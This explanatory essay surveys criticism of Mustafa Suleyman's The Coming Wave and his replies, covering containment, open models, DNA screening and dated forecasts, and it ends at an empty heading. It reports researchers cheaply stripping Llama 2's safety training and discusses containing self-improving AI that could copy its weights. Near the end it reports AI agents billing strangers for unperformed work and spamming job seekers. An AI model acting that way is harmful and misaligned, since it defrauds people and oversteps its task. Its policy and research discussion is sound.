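# Critics of Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave, and his replies

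## What the book argued in September 2023

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave* on 5 September 2023. The book is about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones). Suleyman argues that people will probably fail to keep control of these technologies but must find a way to do so. Some reviewers think his remedies would fail, or would work only through censorship and surveillance. Others think he exaggerated the danger, or object that he was raising money to build the kind of system he was warning about.

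Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help found the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and also worked with London's mayor on human rights policy, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, 2023). In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought it four years later. He moved to a policy job at Google's parent company in 2019, then left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. When the book appeared, he was running Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi and had raised $1.3 billion that June, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind cofounder is tired of knee-jerk bad takes about AI*.

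The title page credits Suleyman "with" Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher whose earlier books include *Human Frontiers*. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Bhaskar contributed. The investment firm Schroders (2024), which co-sponsors a business book prize with the *Financial Times*, calls him the co-author, and both men hold the copyright. But Suleyman is the book's "I", and reviewers treat the argument as his.

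### Why control looks impossible

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar begin by arguing that almost every basic technology, from the plough to the phone, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. According to a review from the US Air Force's Air University, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe. He sees AI and synthetic biology together as the core of the next wave.

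Inventors also lose control over what their inventions lead to. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, but most customers wanted music. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer without intending to. These cases come from the third chapter, part of which *From the Page* (Rowe, 2025) reprinted. Suleyman argues that what has been missing is containment, which the glossary defines as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In the third chapter he adds that it can also mean preventing a technology from spreading at all. Containment goes much further than ordinary regulation. For example, a government can set crash standards for cars, but it could hardly abolish them.

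Suleyman then gives four reasons why AI and synthetic biology should be harder to contain than earlier inventions. He calls them asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a few people with cheap tools can do damage out of all proportion to their numbers. His example, as SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave Part 2, Chapters 7-8 Summary & Analysis* retells it, is a scratch force of Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers in 2022. They fixed small explosives to drones, hit vehicles and a supply base, and forced a Russian retreat. (The example is slightly awkward for a book about danger, since the people with the cheap tools were defending their country. Suleyman's point is that the next group might not be.)

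Hyper-evolution means that the technology improves faster than laws and institutions can adapt. DeepMind's record illustrates the pace. In 2012 the company was working on an algorithm that taught itself simple computer games, and by 2018 it had a program that predicted unknown protein structures. Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* (2023) picks out both milestones from the book.

Omni-use means that one tool serves very many purposes, good and bad. *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, a set of reading notes, gives the example of an AI system that searches for new drugs but can also search for poisons. Restricting one use therefore leaves the others unrestricted, while restricting the tool itself means losing the drugs it could find.

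Autonomy means that systems act with less and less human direction. Suleyman describes AI systems as already "conducting their own R&D cycles", a phrase that Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs quote in *AI's Wave*, their 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

This matters more because people have three strong reasons to press ahead. Companies expect enormous profits, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. The third reason, according to the opening chapter, is an open, distributed culture of research, which a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong summarises as competition for prestige. The two descriptions are compatible, because scientists earn their standing by publishing. Suleyman concludes that many states, firms and groups will go on developing the technology whatever any one of them decides.

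Suleyman is gloomy about the remaining option, governments acting together. He regards the nation-state as the most important agent of containment. It rests on what he calls a grand bargain, in which citizens grant the state a monopoly of force and expect order and public services in return. In a passage quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, he says governments already face declining trust, entrenched inequality and polarised politics. He expects the new technologies to add misinformation, job losses, new kinds of violence and catastrophic accidents. He also expects power to move both towards giant companies and authoritarian governments and towards small groups that live outside the usual social structures. The wave would therefore weaken the institutions that containment depends on when they are most needed.

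### The narrow corridor

Suleyman thinks bans or moratoriums on AI and biotechnology are unlikely, since no state or company will readily give up such valuable powers alone. He also thinks a successful ban would be dangerous, because societies that stop developing technology lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. He wants AI and biotechnology for medicine, clean energy and food.

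Suleyman thinks the opposite course, letting everyone have everything, leads to catastrophe sooner or later, perhaps through an engineered pandemic or a vast cyberattack. He thinks each such event may be unlikely, but that even a slim chance deserves urgent attention. A government frightened enough of those outcomes might try to prevent them by watching everyone all the time. The narrow corridor, or "narrow path" in the book's glossary, lies between the catastrophe that openness could cause and the police state that could grow out of preventing it. Suleyman believes it narrows as the tools become cheaper and more powerful.

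Suleyman concedes at the end of the opening chapter that containment looks out of reach, "and yet for all our sakes, containment must be possible." This "must" expresses how strong a reason he has to want containment, but he has not found a reason to think it can work. He admits that nobody yet has a plan for achieving it, and writes of his own case for impossibility, "There is nothing I want more than to be proven wrong here". A reader who accepts the first three-quarters of the book may well finish it less hopeful than its author, as several critics did.

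### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman expected disbelief and called it "pessimism aversion", the tendency to ignore or play down a forecast because it is unpleasant. He thinks this tendency is strongest among elites and illustrates it with two meetings.

A few years after the founding of DeepMind, Suleyman told a dozen technology founders and executives that AI could put large numbers of people out of work. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* of a mob with clubs and torches. The audience told him that AI would create new jobs, and moved on to the next presentation. At a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, a professor described the falling price of DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order, and concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The participants squirmed, looked for reasons why this could not be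 true, and went out to dinner. Suleyman went too, and counts himself among those who had looked away for too long.

Both stories are believable, but explaining why people dismiss a warning doesn't show that the warning is right. Suleyman sets out the sceptics' case that change is slower than he thinks, institutions cope well with crises, and past prophets of doom were wrong. In the opening chapter, he responds mostly by describing those who make this case as secure, powerful people who dislike challenges to the established order.

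Suleyman also stretches the term "pessimism-averse" to cover people who share his alarm. He calls trusting in well-made regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer", in a line that Business Monthly quotes. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Coming Wave*, he argues separately that regulators move more slowly than the technology and that rules would have to work coherently across many countries. Critics can test that argument much more easily than a charge of wishful thinking.

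### Ten steps

Regulation is therefore only one part of what Suleyman proposes. His last full chapter sets out ten steps, which work outwards from computer code and DNA to international treaties.

1. Governments and companies should fund safety research in AI and biology on the scale of the Apollo programme, and every AI system should have a dependable off switch.
2. Auditors should check that safety measures work as their designers intended.
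3. Governments should use choke points, such as the few manufacturers of advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Critics of the technology should help to build it, since Suleyman thinks practitioners have the best chance of changing its course.
5. Companies should build a purpose beyond profit into the way they work.
6. Governments should develop technology themselves as well as regulate it, and should license the most sophisticated AI systems.
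7. States should agree on limits that cross borders, in a modern counterpart to the nuclear treaties.
8. Developers should share their failures openly so that others can learn from them, as the aviation industry does after a crash.
9. Members of the public should form movements that demand containment.
10. All these efforts should fit together, so that each strengthens the others.

Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* calls the steps "generally sensible", and taken one at a time most of them are. Some had been tried much more than others. The United States was already using choke points in 2023, having restricted exports of advanced chips to China the year before. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman guessed that relying on the weaker chips still on sale slowed Chinese developers by 30% to 50%, and he expected a much bigger effect once the next generation of chips came out and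 they couldn't buy it.

The fifth step had a worse history. Suleyman was recommending to the whole industry something he had spent years failing to get from Google, a fairly well-disposed employer. While there, he helped set up an ethics board of nine independent members, who would have had no legal power to block a product. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. He and his colleagues had also tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. By his account, the board's collapse alarmed Google's parent company, which then dropped the idea.

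The fourth of the ten steps, that people who worry about AI should work on it, is the most contentious. The LessWrong *Book review* argues that it relies on controversial assumptions that Suleyman never properly explains.

### Powerful tools in many hands

Suleyman's main fear in *The Coming Wave* is the spread of power, rather than a machine that escapes and takes over. "The primary threat to the nation-state is the proliferation of power," he told 80,000 Hours in the week of publication. He pictured individuals with the capabilities of an organisation or even a state, much as social media had given anyone the reach of a newspaper. He had also proposed a Modern Turing Test, which judges an AI by whether it can make money in the real world. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of the book, singles out one of the resulting dangers, a disgruntled individual who uses off-the-shelf AI to make a deadly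 virus.

This is why he worried about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He was concerned about future models a hundred or even ten thousand times larger than those that existed. He thought Meta's Llama 2, then the best known, had added nothing material to the risk of catastrophe, and he was glad people had it. He also called the misuse of centralised power "equally bad", so the remedy could not be to hand everything to a few governments or firms.

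Suleyman did not entirely dismiss the risk of AI escaping human control. Autonomy is one of his four features, and he told Wiblin there was a "nontrivial" probability of some kind of existential threat within a decade. He named two capabilities that should make developers hesitate: a model's freedom to set its own goals and act without human oversight, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each version is better at producing the next. But in 2023 he saw no sign that either required a slowdown yet, and the LessWrong reviewer counted just one sentence in the book on avoiding them.

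This emphasis was partly tactical. Suleyman said that years of talk about superintelligence had put policymakers off, while national security officials listened when he spoke of terrorists and hostile states. It also reflected his own view, since he called the picture of a model that gets "out of the box" and deceives its makers a distraction and "the wrong metaphor".

The book was a bestseller and was mostly well received. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, and it was a finalist for the 2023 *Financial Times* and Schroders Business Book of the Year, which went to Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong*. The publicity page *Praise for The Coming Wave* includes endorsements from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li, and Suleyman's business partner Reid Hoffman. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That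 'Make Sense of the World'* reported that Gates said in December 2024 that he recommends it more than any other book on AI.

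## Can containment work without censorship and surveillance? Reviews since 2023 and his answers

Mitcham and Fuchs thought the policy proposals were the most problematic part of Suleyman and Bhaskar's book, and several other critics agree, although Yuval Noah Harari's endorsement in the front of the paperback credits it with "practical solutions". The critics' reasons differ, but reviewers often conflate them. Some think nobody could enforce containment, while others think a government could, but only through censorship and surveillance. Containment might also be unnecessary, if ordinary law and public disgust are enough to stop the worst uses. The same plan can be unworkable against one technology and oppressive against another, so it helps to consider particular rules.

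### Who would enforce it?

Scott Shapiro, a law professor at Yale, doubted Suleyman's proposals for an international treaty and for companies to spend 20% of their research money on safety in his *Guardian* review of September 2023. Both would require companies and governments to act against their immediate interests, and Suleyman spends most of the book explaining why they won't.

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set itself a similar 20% target, promising that share of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. A law might have forced OpenAI to keep its promise, but inspectors would still have had to decide what counts as safety research. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that larger models are easier to align,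 meaning easier to make behave as people intend, and on that view a company could count building a bigger model as safety research.

Mitcham and Fuchs object to Suleyman's call for an "Apollo program" on safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was hard, but everyone knew what success would look like. An international AI safety programme would be what planners call a wicked problem, because the people involved disagree about what would count as a solution.

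Peter McCluskey makes a narrower version of this point in his LessWrong *Book review*. He thinks a central programme might suit research with an agreed aim, such as working out what happens inside a model. But researchers don't agree on how to tell an AI what goals to follow, and one big project could discourage new approaches that might be safer. This is more useful than a blanket objection because it indicates which research would be worth funding.

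Captain Brad Worley's criticism in his Air University review is more sweeping: he calls most or all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost. But some of the steps are fairly mundane, such as auditing AI companies, and Suleyman had thought about who should do it. He worried that academics given access to a company's models might later take what they learned to a competitor. He preferred commercial security testers, who already have clearance and a business reason to keep secrets. They could still say publicly whether a company had met a standard. The weakness is that testers who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, but financial auditors have the same incentive, and governments still require financial audits.

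The treaty is much harder. Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, reviewing the book in 2025 for the US National Defense University's *Joint Force Quarterly*, accept Suleyman's account of the problem but not his reliance on the nation-state. They think no state could contain these technologies alone, since almost anyone could eventually use what China or America develops. States would therefore have to give up some sovereignty, either to a world government or something much weaker. They think states choose to compete and could cooperate instead.

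Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. This argument is better than most arguments for treaties because it doesn't depend on goodwill. However, a government may believe that its own system will be controllable. The argument also doesn't extend to tools that work as intended. States have a strong interest in AI that discovers drugs or breaks into a rival's networks, and Suleyman's main fear in 2023 was that such tools would spread.

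### Which rules?

McCluskey complains that he can only guess what Suleyman means by containment. The opening chapter describes it as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that work "at every possible level", which excludes very little. Worley asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether it agreed with the book, and Gemini replied that it had no opinions. He took this as a small example of containment, because Google had limited what the chatbot would say. Whether containment is possible has no single answer if the term covers both a limit on a chatbot's replies and a global treaty.

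McCluskey also wanted to know which rules would be easier to enforce. Suleyman gave part of an answer in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (September 2023). He wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, and cited passenger aircraft, which strict licensing has made extremely safe. He thought control would remain possible because AI depends on physical chips and fibre-optic cables. Even a model that anyone could download would be on the internet, which he called "quite a well-policed environment".

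The comparison with aircraft works for the companies that train the largest models, because there are few of them and they need enormous numbers of chips. It doesn't work for a model that its developer has released, because people can copy a file, unlike an aeroplane. The ease of finding pirated films is also a reason to doubt that the internet is well policed. McCluskey raises the problem of copying in response to the book's proposal to limit it for a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. He doesn't see how anyone could do that without drastic restrictions on where people may use the weights, or how to make sure an AI can't copy its own.

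So the rules that look enforceable are those that apply to a few large, visible organisations, and these rules also require the least spying.

### Censorship and surveillance

Shapiro quoted the book's phrase "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders" and raised the First Amendment's protection of free speech in the United States. The amendment is a serious obstacle to any rule against publishing, but much less of one to rules about who may buy advanced chips. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unsettled whether it also protects a model's weights, which nobody can read as an argument.

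Shapiro's worry is justified for one of Suleyman's own proposals, which is to keep AI models out of electioneering. When 80,000 Hours asked which safety commitments should become legally binding, he suggested audits of how large models are, rules against coaching people to make weapons, and a declaration that nobody should use AI models for electioneering. He said a voter shouldn't even be able to ask a chatbot how two candidates differ. He admitted that this would remove useful information, but thought the loss worth accepting. He also knew that people would use downloadable models anyway, and wanted the big providers to forbid electioneering in their terms of service to make it harder and more of a taboo. A company may refuse to discuss candidates, but a law that made every company refuse would restrict political speech, which American courts protect most strongly, and would still miss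 the people most determined to cheat.

Not all containment needs censorship or mass surveillance, which Suleyman also fears. In one of the book's examples, a person makes a deadly virus with DNA ordered online. A firm that makes DNA to order can use software to compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches closely, staff check who the customer is and why they want it, and can refuse the order. Many of the larger firms have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

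Screening would catch someone who orders a recognisable piece of the smallpox virus without a good reason. It could miss someone who uses a firm that doesn't screen, or splits an order into short pieces and sends them to several firms. It would also miss anyone who uses a benchtop DNA synthesiser, which according to the book costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine. Screening can also miss new sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. They helped write a patch that fixed most of the problem, but not all of it.

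Even so, screening requires very little surveillance. Suppose firms receive a million orders a year and the software flags one in a thousand. Staff then make 1,000 checks, all on customers who have already given a name and an address. To find a dangerous customer by monitoring individuals instead, a government would have to follow everyone with graduate training in biology and everyone who might be teaching themselves online. It would have to track what millions of people read and buy, and what some of them do in their garages.

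Suleyman tells the story of the seminar on DNA synthesisers as an example of denial. Some of the audience had answered that surely someone could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. They were complacent to assume that somebody had already done so, but given the above, these were roughly the right things to do.

### The dispute over open models

An open-weight model has no equivalent of the DNA firm, since nobody needs to order anything once the file is public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who reviewed the book for the *Washington Post* in September 2023, defended openness as a way to find faults. Outsiders can examine an open model themselves instead of depending on what its owner lets them see, as they must with a closed one.

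Suleyman, who had a financial interest in limiting open models, agreed with more of this than his critics might expect. He told 80,000 Hours that letting many people play with open models was the easiest way to find out what the models could and couldn't do, and to persuade people that safety mattered. He said he had "clearly" meant future generations of models, and had taken a lot of heat for it. A critic compared his plan to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called the comparison "absolutely spot on", but still thought people had to discuss the plan.

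These positions are consistent, because a danger can be real and also very hard to prevent. But conceding that a plan is like catching rain does not answer the critics' point about enforcement.

Suleyman's fallback was to make the models safer before their release. Developers could leave material about biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. He was wrong to think that removing the refusal training was "certainly not trivial" and needed significant expertise. Within two months, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish had undone the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Leaving out dangerous material is more promising because there is less for anyone to uncover, though someone with the right data could add it back.

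Giansiracusa's point also has a limit, because faults have to be repaired as well as found. When a chatbot runs on a company's computers, the company can repair a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but the faulty copies remain, and people who want the fault will keep them. This hardly matters for weak models, where openness probably does more good than harm. But if a model could help someone make a pathogen, one bad release might be enough to cause serious harm. Suleyman's own test is how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already find on the web, and that seems about right.

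### Would ordinary law be enough?

Shapiro thought Suleyman underrated the restraints societies already have, and he gave two examples. The first was the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The second was the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when Shapiro wrote.

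This point has some merit. In the extract that Rowe reprinted, Suleyman compares the makers of the atomic bomb, who had no power to prevent a nuclear war, to Henry Ford, who had no power to prevent a car crash. Ford did lack that power, but driving tests, speed limits and seat belts have prevented many accidents without anyone having to contain the car.

The gene-edited twins are a weaker precedent than they seem. He Jiankui was punished only after he had broken the taboo, and the world learned the details because he wanted recognition. Someone planning mass murder would want secrecy, at least until it was too late to stop the attack, and wouldn't mind causing disgust. Prison deters when the harm is limited and the culprit expects to survive. The taboo may also be fading, since by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research into editing embryos.

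The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has banned a few practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. So Shapiro was right that democracies could legislate. But the law exempts military uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. The Act is also odd evidence that containment is unnecessary, because if it counts as ordinary law, so does much of what Suleyman asked for. Mitcham and Fuchs read the same European efforts as attempts to carry out two of his ten steps, greater government involvement and international agreement.

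### What two governments did in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. Suleyman had suggested something similar three years earlier, when he told Axios that governments could apply domestically the thinking behind the export controls on China, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

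The episode counts against the view that nobody can enforce containment. A government took two leading models away from their users without having to monitor them or censor any web pages, because Anthropic controlled access. It threatened liberty in another way, since officials who can withdraw a product under unpublished rules can also do so for bad reasons. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Aviation authorities, by contrast, publish their rules, so a manufacturer can read them before it builds an aircraft.

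China's draft export controls show a limit of this sort of power. In October 2026 the government proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. One reason may be that Chinese companies gain influence from their open models, but an export ban on a file that anyone can already download would achieve little anyway.

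### From many hands to one machine

By this time Suleyman was using "containment" for something rather different. In November 2025, as head of Microsoft AI, he announced his new superintelligence team in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). There he explains "contain" as "secure and control", and applies it to a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Since the system could go on improving itself, people would have to keep containing it forever. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could do this, and he invites anyone who finds this too dramatic to send a rebuttal.

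Suleyman proposes to avoid the problem by building "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that people keep within limits. It would tend to specialise in a field such as medicine and have little autonomy. His example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. He argues that such specialised systems are easier to contain and align.

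That may be true, but MAI-DxO is a weak example of it. The system works by directing general-purpose language models, and it got its best results with one of OpenAI's, so somebody still has to build and control the general model. Another of the essay's main applications, an AI companion for everyone, doesn't seem specialised at all, since it would teach, organise and give advice on almost anything.

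In January 2026 he went further and argued that containment must come before alignment. The news story *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his post on X: "You can't steer something you can't control." Containment here means enforcing limits on an AI and restricting its ability to act, while alignment means getting it to care enough about people not to harm them. LatestLY reported the same argument on 11 January. He had told Bloomberg in December 2025 that containment and alignment were both red lines no company should cross, and conceded that this was a novel position in the industry.

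There is a good case for putting containment first, because it is much easier for engineers to check whether a system has access to the internet or a bank account than to check what it cares about. If they have misjudged its aims, the limits may reduce the harm. But a system with no access to anything isn't very useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen the limits. The limits also matter most when the system is much more capable than the people enforcing them, which is when they are least likely to hold. Suleyman seems to agree. In The Hans India's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control*, he says that superintelligence would be very hard to contain or align, and calls it an "anti-goal". If containment must come first, that is an argument against building unlimited superintelligence until someone knows how to contain it.

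Suleyman has not officially changed what he means by containment. The 2025 paperback keeps the old definition, which covers whole technologies, and the November essay still mentions "bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". But his emphasis has shifted a long way. In 2023 he worried mostly about who would have the tools, and dismissed the picture of a model escaping from its box. By 2026 he was writing mostly about what a system might do by itself. Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published his conversation with Harari that November as *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). It is about whether a future of vastly greater intelligence will help people to understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

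The newer meaning of containment largely avoids the objection about censorship and surveillance. Microsoft can restrict what its own AI is allowed to do without reading anybody's messages or banning any publication, but this doesn't restrain anyone else. Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely than careful ones, and says companies and governments will have to coordinate to solve it. That brings back the difficulty that Shapiro, Mitcham and Fuchs raised about the original plan. The newer meaning also doesn't resolve the book's concern about a person with a garage laboratory, since a DNA firm that checks its orders is still more useful against that threat than a well-contained chatbot.

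## Was the danger exaggerated? The forecasts against events, 2023 to 2026

Checking DNA orders is such a small burden that it is worth doing even if the danger is small. Licences, treaties and limits on open models are far more burdensome, so the case for them depends on how likely the disasters Suleyman warns of are and how soon they could happen. Several reviewers thought he had overstated both.

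### Would progress stall?

AI research has had several "winters", long periods when early promise faded and funding dried up. In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, Shapiro (2023) thought Suleyman had disregarded the chance of another, which would give societies more time to adapt. Giansiracusa liked the book much more, but in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) he accused Suleyman of "taking exponential progress as a given when it isn't". Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, he pointed out that chatbots were expensive to run, confidently stated falsehoods and had not weakened Google's dominance of web search.

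Giansiracusa was right that past growth doesn't guarantee future growth, and Suleyman was describing the past when he told VentureBeat that AI models had grown a billionfold in a decade. But no AI winter has come since. By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions) could start online shops, advertise them and sell to strangers largely on their own, as Faisal reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

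Progress has been uneven, though. Andon Labs, a start-up, studies how AI agents behave in the real world. Its test *Vending-Bench 2* gives models $500 and a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. Grok 4.6 finished with an average of $9,047 and its successor, Grok 4.7, with $10,537. But Claude Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

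Shapiro said only that an AI winter was a real possibility, and one could still come. But a government that had counted on one in 2023 would have lost three years it could have used to prepare.

### Is it really a wave?

John Naughton, writing in the *Observer*, and Mitcham and Fuchs objected that the metaphor of a wave makes technology look unstoppable, when companies, investors and governments choose to develop it.

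Suleyman's list of 24 earlier general-purpose technologies has a related flaw, since a technology is called general-purpose only if it has spread. Human reproductive cloning, which many countries banned before anyone had made it work, could never appear on such a list. The list therefore can't show how often societies manage to hold a technology back.

The objection is weaker as a prediction. Companies and governments do make choices, but those choices are fairly predictable while each fears falling behind the others. Even Giansiracusa accepted that technological waves are nearly unstoppable. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but they were available again within three weeks.

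### How much should a small chance count?

Shapiro also objected that Suleyman pushes costly proposals while conceding that the catastrophes he describes are "tail risks", meaning very bad but unlikely. One of them is an engineered virus that kills half the people it infects and causes more than a billion deaths within months.

A small chance of disaster can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an event that kills a billion people is 0.1% a year. The expected toll is then a million deaths a year, which is more than malaria causes. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 3%.

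This doesn't settle the matter, because the 0.1% is disputed. If the true figure is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 1,000 deaths a year, and many ordinary dangers deserve more money. Nobody can work out the right figure from past cases, since there has never been an engineered pandemic on this scale. The lack of a catastrophe since 2023 doesn't help much either. Three years without one would be 99.7% likely if the annual chance were 0.1%, and still 73% likely if it were 10%.

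The case for a policy also depends on how much it would reduce the expected toll. If DNA screening removed a tenth of the risk, it would save an expected 100,000 lives a year on the higher figure and 100 on the lower one. That might justify screening in either case, but it wouldn't justify censorship in both.

Shapiro thought climate change was more urgent. July 2023 was the hottest month on record, and he wrote, "Containing carbon, not AI, is the defining challenge of our era." The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, counting only malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. The invented virus would cause as many expected deaths if it had a one in 4,000 chance of occurring each year. Shapiro's ranking therefore depends on the same unknown probability, although he is right that the harm from climate change is much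 more certain. Governments can also work on both problems.

He made a better point about Suleyman's optimism when he asked why AI can't solve containment too if it will solve climate change. He suggested waiting a few years and asking ChatGPT-5, -6 or -7. Suleyman told VentureBeat that he would "never say AI alone can do this", only that meeting such challenges would be much harder without it. That claim is more modest and more plausible, because even if an AI system can design a better battery or draft a treaty, governments still have to build the power grid and sign the treaty.

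### A warning that sounds like hype

Worley called the book "overly alarmist". He thought it dwelt on worst cases, such as states that watch everyone, and left out the possibility that people would adapt to the technology gradually. He concluded that the wave "may or may not come to pass". That conclusion is hard to disprove and offers little help to anyone deciding what to do.

McCluskey, who takes the dangers seriously, complained instead that an average reader would find it hard to tell Suleyman's warnings from the usual hype about new technology. He admitted that he didn't know how Suleyman could have done better, and that he himself had mostly failed to persuade a group of superforecasters the year before. He wished the book had included a graph showing AI systems becoming more general. He said a program built to play Go had once been useless at chess, but developers now spent much of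 their effort suppressing abilities they didn't want.

Besides making the charge of "pessimism aversion", Suleyman told one interviewer that the book was "a provocation" and that many people lack the courage to predict things. He complained to VentureBeat about "knee-jerk bad takes" and said that hype leads people to assume there is no substance behind it. In his view, some critics worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about distant superintelligence, while almost everyone missed the "middle layer" of risk over the next few years, when AI would help bad actors achieve their aims. He told 80,000 Hours that talk of superintelligence had made this neglect worse, and that officials who barely knew the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) had heard the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

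None of this helps a reader who can't judge the technology. McCluskey advised taking the forecasts with clear dates more seriously than the vague ones, and enough time has passed to check some of the dated ones.

### The Modern Turing Test

Suleyman's best-known forecast is about his Modern Turing Test, in which an AI has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things on Amazon. He wrote in the book that an AI would probably pass within a year with a few minor human interventions, and on its own within three to five years. He told 80,000 Hours that the human might register the company and manage the bank account, while the AI would devise a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and arrange delivery.

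By late 2026 AI agents were nowhere near this. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* put three leading models in charge of 15 real online businesses, and every one lost money. According to Faisal, each business started with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The agents could advertise but not send unsolicited messages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost $256. These figures exclude the cost of running the models.

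Trials longer than three days have gone badly too. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. Five months later it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna even had human staff, one of whom said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that an agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm took $5,700 in sales in about a month and spent more than $16,000. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

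Agents do much better in simulations, where customers are evidently easier to win than in real life. Andon Labs reported that the best model in the vending-machine test, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money.

So Suleyman's one-year forecast was wrong. His forecast for a fully autonomous success runs until about September 2028 and could still come true. He made a safer forecast in December 2025, when he told Bloomberg (2025) that his interviewer would very probably be able to buy her next Christmas presents through an AI agent. Agents can already pay for their own advertising, so they can presumably buy presents too.

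These failures are less reassuring about misuse, since cheating people takes less skill than running a good business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours the models had earned nothing, but one had billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. The researchers cancelled the invoices at once. Nobody had asked for fraud or spam, but a person who wanted them could have told the models to continue.

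### Open models and AI acting by itself

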